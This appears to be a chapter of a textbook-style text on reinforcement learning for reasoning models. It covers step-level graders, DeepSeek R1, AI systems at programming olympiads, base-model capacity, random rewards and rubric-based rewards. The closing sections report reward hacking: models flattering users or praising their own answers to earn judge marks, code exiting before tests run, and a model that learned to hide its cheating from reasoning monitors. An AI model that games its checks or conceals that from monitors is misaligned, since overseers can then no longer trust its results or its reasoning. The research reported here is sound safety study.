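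The best-known evidence for step grading comes from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems. They trained one reward model to predict whether each step was correct, and another using only whether the final answer was right.

The step grader scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, which gives the probability that every step is correct. A single doubtful step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.16.

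A language model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and each grader chose one. The step grader chose a correct solution for 78.2% of a set of 500 problems. On newer exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, it did so for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer-only grader. Those two graders had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller graders on identical solutions, and the step grader again chose correct solutions more often.

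None of this tested reinforcement learning. The model that wrote the solutions never changed, so it could not learn what fooled the grader. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had earlier found little difference in final accuracy between the two kinds of feedback on primary-school problems. It suggested that rewarding the answer works unusually well in maths because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. That may be less true in other subjects.

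DeepSeek tried step grading for R1 and dropped it for three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models were not reliable enough, and people cannot label steps on the scale required.
- A model that learns to grade steps can be fooled, and retraining it makes the whole process more complicated.

DeepSeek agreed that a step grader is good at choosing among finished answers. The two companies' results are compatible because a grader can be accurate on ordinary solutions and still have weaknesses that thousands of training steps would expose.

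DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search that had worked for AlphaGo Zero. The number of possible continuations grows far faster in text than in Go, where a position has at most a few hundred legal moves. DeepSeek capped how far each branch could spread, which sometimes left the model stuck with a poor line of reasoning. The company also struggled to train a network to evaluate unfinished answers. Without accurate evaluations, the search could not produce better examples for the model to learn from, as it had for AlphaGo Zero.

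Researchers have not given up on grading steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists dense feedback as its strength and warns that a model may learn to write steps that merely sound correct. Recent methods try to keep the feedback while removing the parts that people have to label or that a learner can fool:

- *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a grader to mark every step and then give a verdict on the whole solution, but rewards it only for the verdict. The marks should become accurate to the extent that the verdict depends on them.
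- *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with programmed checks on each step. This suits tasks that divide into operations with well-defined inputs and outputs.
- *VeriGate* (2026) combines a learned step grader with a trusted check on the final answer.

In all three, an automatic check still provides the feedback people trust most.

### Programming contests

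*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two systems that OpenAI used to compare human strategies with learned ones at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high-school students. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs for each of six problems, and the maximum score is 600.

The first, o1-ioi, competed in 2024 using a human-designed procedure made for the contest. It split each problem into its separately scored parts, wrote 10,000 programs for each part, and ran them on test inputs that the model had generated. It then grouped programs that gave identical outputs and ranked the groups with a formula. The system scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions chosen at random from the same programs. A gold medal required about 360 points, which o1-ioi would just have reached with 10,000 submissions per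 problem.

The later model o3 was trained with much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave it each problem whole, had it write 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64 on the same problems. It had also learned on its own to check a fast program by writing a slow, simple one and comparing their outputs.

This is a good example of more training making a hand-designed procedure unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that the procedure no longer helped, because OpenAI did not report a score for o3 with the procedure.

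Later results suggest that it might have helped. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Their procedure also grouped programs by output, then had the model compare programs from different groups in a tournament. It scored enough points for a gold medal at IOI 2025. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning, which is close to the rule that worked for o3, did worse than choosing at random.

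*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, that outscored every contestant at IOI 2026. It ran during the contest with the same limits on time and submissions as the contestants. In each of five rounds, it wrote at least 200 programs per problem, submitted ten, and used the scores to write better ones.

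| System | Contest | How it chose submissions | Score | Gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 2024 | At random | 156 | About 360 |
| o1-ioi | 2024 | Designed grouping and ranking | 213 | About 360 |
| o3 | 2024 | Most computation | 395.64 | About 360 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | Longest reasoning | 277.36 | 438.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | At random | 300.10 | 438.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | Designed grouping and tournament | 446.75 | 438.3 |
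| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 2026 | Designed rounds with feedback | 535.4 | 361.12 |

The best human contestant in 2026 scored 498.27. The winning system had the same amount of time as the human contestants but more computing resources, using up to 760 GPUs.

These procedures contain knowledge about contests, such as how scoring works and how many submissions remain, but not algorithms for solving the problems. They also seem to be getting simpler in one respect, as Ficek and colleagues no longer split each problem into parts but instead let the model decide which part to work on.

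### What the base model supplies

Success at AIME or the IOI could mean that models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, or that base models can already reason and the training makes them do so more reliably.

DeepSeek gives the base model much of the credit. The model's training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not added these deliberately. In early attempts, two smaller base models showed no meaningful improvement on AIME, while three larger ones improved substantially.

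The company also checked whether its success depended on text from earlier reasoning models by training Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released the first such model in September 2024. After about 10,000 updates, the trained model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 problems, against 7.9% for the standard version. Copying text from earlier reasoning models therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this model's training had also included a large amount of human mathematics.

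*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this question using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model might solve problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, but after training solve A in 90% and never solve B.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
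| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning are far better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models can solve more problems if they have enough tries. This held in maths, programming and problems with images. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, accuracy on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

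Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them itself.

By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. For a small model, imitation can also take less compute than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that a 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on AIME through reinforcement learning and 72.6% by imitating R1. Similarly, imitation raised the score of Ficek and colleagues' smaller contest model on IOI 2025 from 21.7% to 46.7% of the available points, and reinforcement learning then added less than two percentage points.

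The teachers in these experiments were other language models, so the examples did not come directly from humans. R1 had acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning. For a small model, the practical choice is often between discovering a strategy and copying it from a larger model that already uses it.

The pass@k result is solid for the models Yue and colleagues tested, but it has two limits. First, a solution that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can recognise it, so making it appear nearly every time is a real improvement. Second, the training runs were fairly small, and the researchers left open whether more training would change the outcome. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that, after much longer training on more varied tasks, a small model solved some puzzles that its base model never solved in any of the attempts tested. *Curriculum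 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned order of tasks can also take a model beyond its base.

We would expect this from the arithmetic of GRPO. A problem that the base model almost never solves gives no feedback, so training on a fixed set of hard problems mostly improves what the model can already do. Training on easier problems can teach it skills that let it start solving the harder ones, as moving the bases closer together did in Generals.io.

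#### Teaching a habit first

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) studies what a base model needs to improve. The researchers gave two small models, Qwen and Llama, the same training on using arithmetic to combine a few numbers into a target. Qwen improved far more. It already had habits, such as checking its work and going back after a mistake, that Llama rarely showed.

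The researchers then trained Llama to imitate examples that contained these habits. After that, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as it had improved Qwen. Whether the examples reached the right answer hardly mattered. A few examples of how to search were enough to get learning started, and the reward could then be used to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The task was narrow and the models were small, but the result is consistent with R1-Zero, whose base model was presumably trained on many texts in which people correct themselves.

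### Rewards at random

An experiment by Shao and colleagues suggests that much of the improvement credited to a reward can come from the base model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised the model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

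Llama and OLMo models improved little with random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025. Researchers have offered several explanations.

GRPO limits how far an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, but a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Shao and colleagues suggested that this strengthens a model's existing tendencies, including Qwen's useful tendency to reason in code. Others calculate that the effect is too small to matter.

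**Memorised problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation inside Qwen models but not inside Llama or OLMo.

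*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A model that scores low at first because the format is unfamiliar can gain a lot just by learning to present its answers properly.

Memorisation is a convincing explanation for much of the gain on MATH-500, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on synthetic problems too. In one experiment, two versions of an OLMo model, saved at different points in its original training on text, learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. The version from the end of general training gained 2.9 percentage points on average. The later version, which had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a collection that people had selected for quality and relevance to such tasks, gained 13.7 points.

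The best individual runs improved much more than the average. One went from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain across the 16 runs in its group was 4.5 points. Picking out the best run requires knowing the right answers, so the averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards can do.

Mao and colleagues also found that a model's current score poorly predicts how much training can improve it. Two versions that both solved 3.5% of the problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. A few billion well-chosen tokens may therefore matter more than the details of the reward. Tests of a new reward should also compare it with a random one, preferably on problems newer than the model.

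### Tasks without an automatic check

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training for this reason. For tasks such as writing, it relied on human-checked examples and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

A rubric is one way to extend training to these tasks. An expert or a language model lists what a good response to a particular request should contain and gives each item a weight. A second language model then checks the response against the list. For a question about a headache after a fall, the rubric might be:

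| A good response … | Weight |
|---|---|
| explains which symptoms need emergency care | 5 |
| asks about medicines that thin the blood | 3 |
| uses plain language | 2 |

A response that does everything except ask about medicines earns 7 out of 10, or 0.7. The formula is a weighted sum, like a walking robot's reward, but someone writes a new one for each request.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote the rubrics with the help of reference answers. Models trained with these rubrics scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, on a medical benchmark than models trained with a judge that gave each response a single overall score. Physicians wrote the benchmark's criteria, so it is a serious test of medical content. But it also uses rubrics to grade responses, which probably favours models trained with rubrics.

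A response that lists every warning a doctor could think of would meet most of the headache rubric's criteria, and nothing in the rubric penalises it for being exhausting to read. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models learned a cruder trick, opening with a compliment to the user or adding praise for their own answer, which earned them higher marks from the judge. The researchers added another rubric that penalised this, much as the Dota 2 team added a penalty when its heroes crowded into one lane.

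Automatic checks can fail too, because a program can pass a set of tests without being correct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that, during training, found ways to pass tests without solving the task. Sometimes its code made the program exit before the tests ran. The researchers could often spot the cheating because the model wrote about it in its reasoning. When they penalised the model for such reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

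Whether a model finds a flaw depends partly on its ability. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to produce the behaviour that triggers an error cannot exploit it. In one study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of a similar size did not. The amount of training also matters, as does how easily the model can earn the reward honestly. A test suite that was safe for one model may therefore need repairs before a team uses it to train the next.
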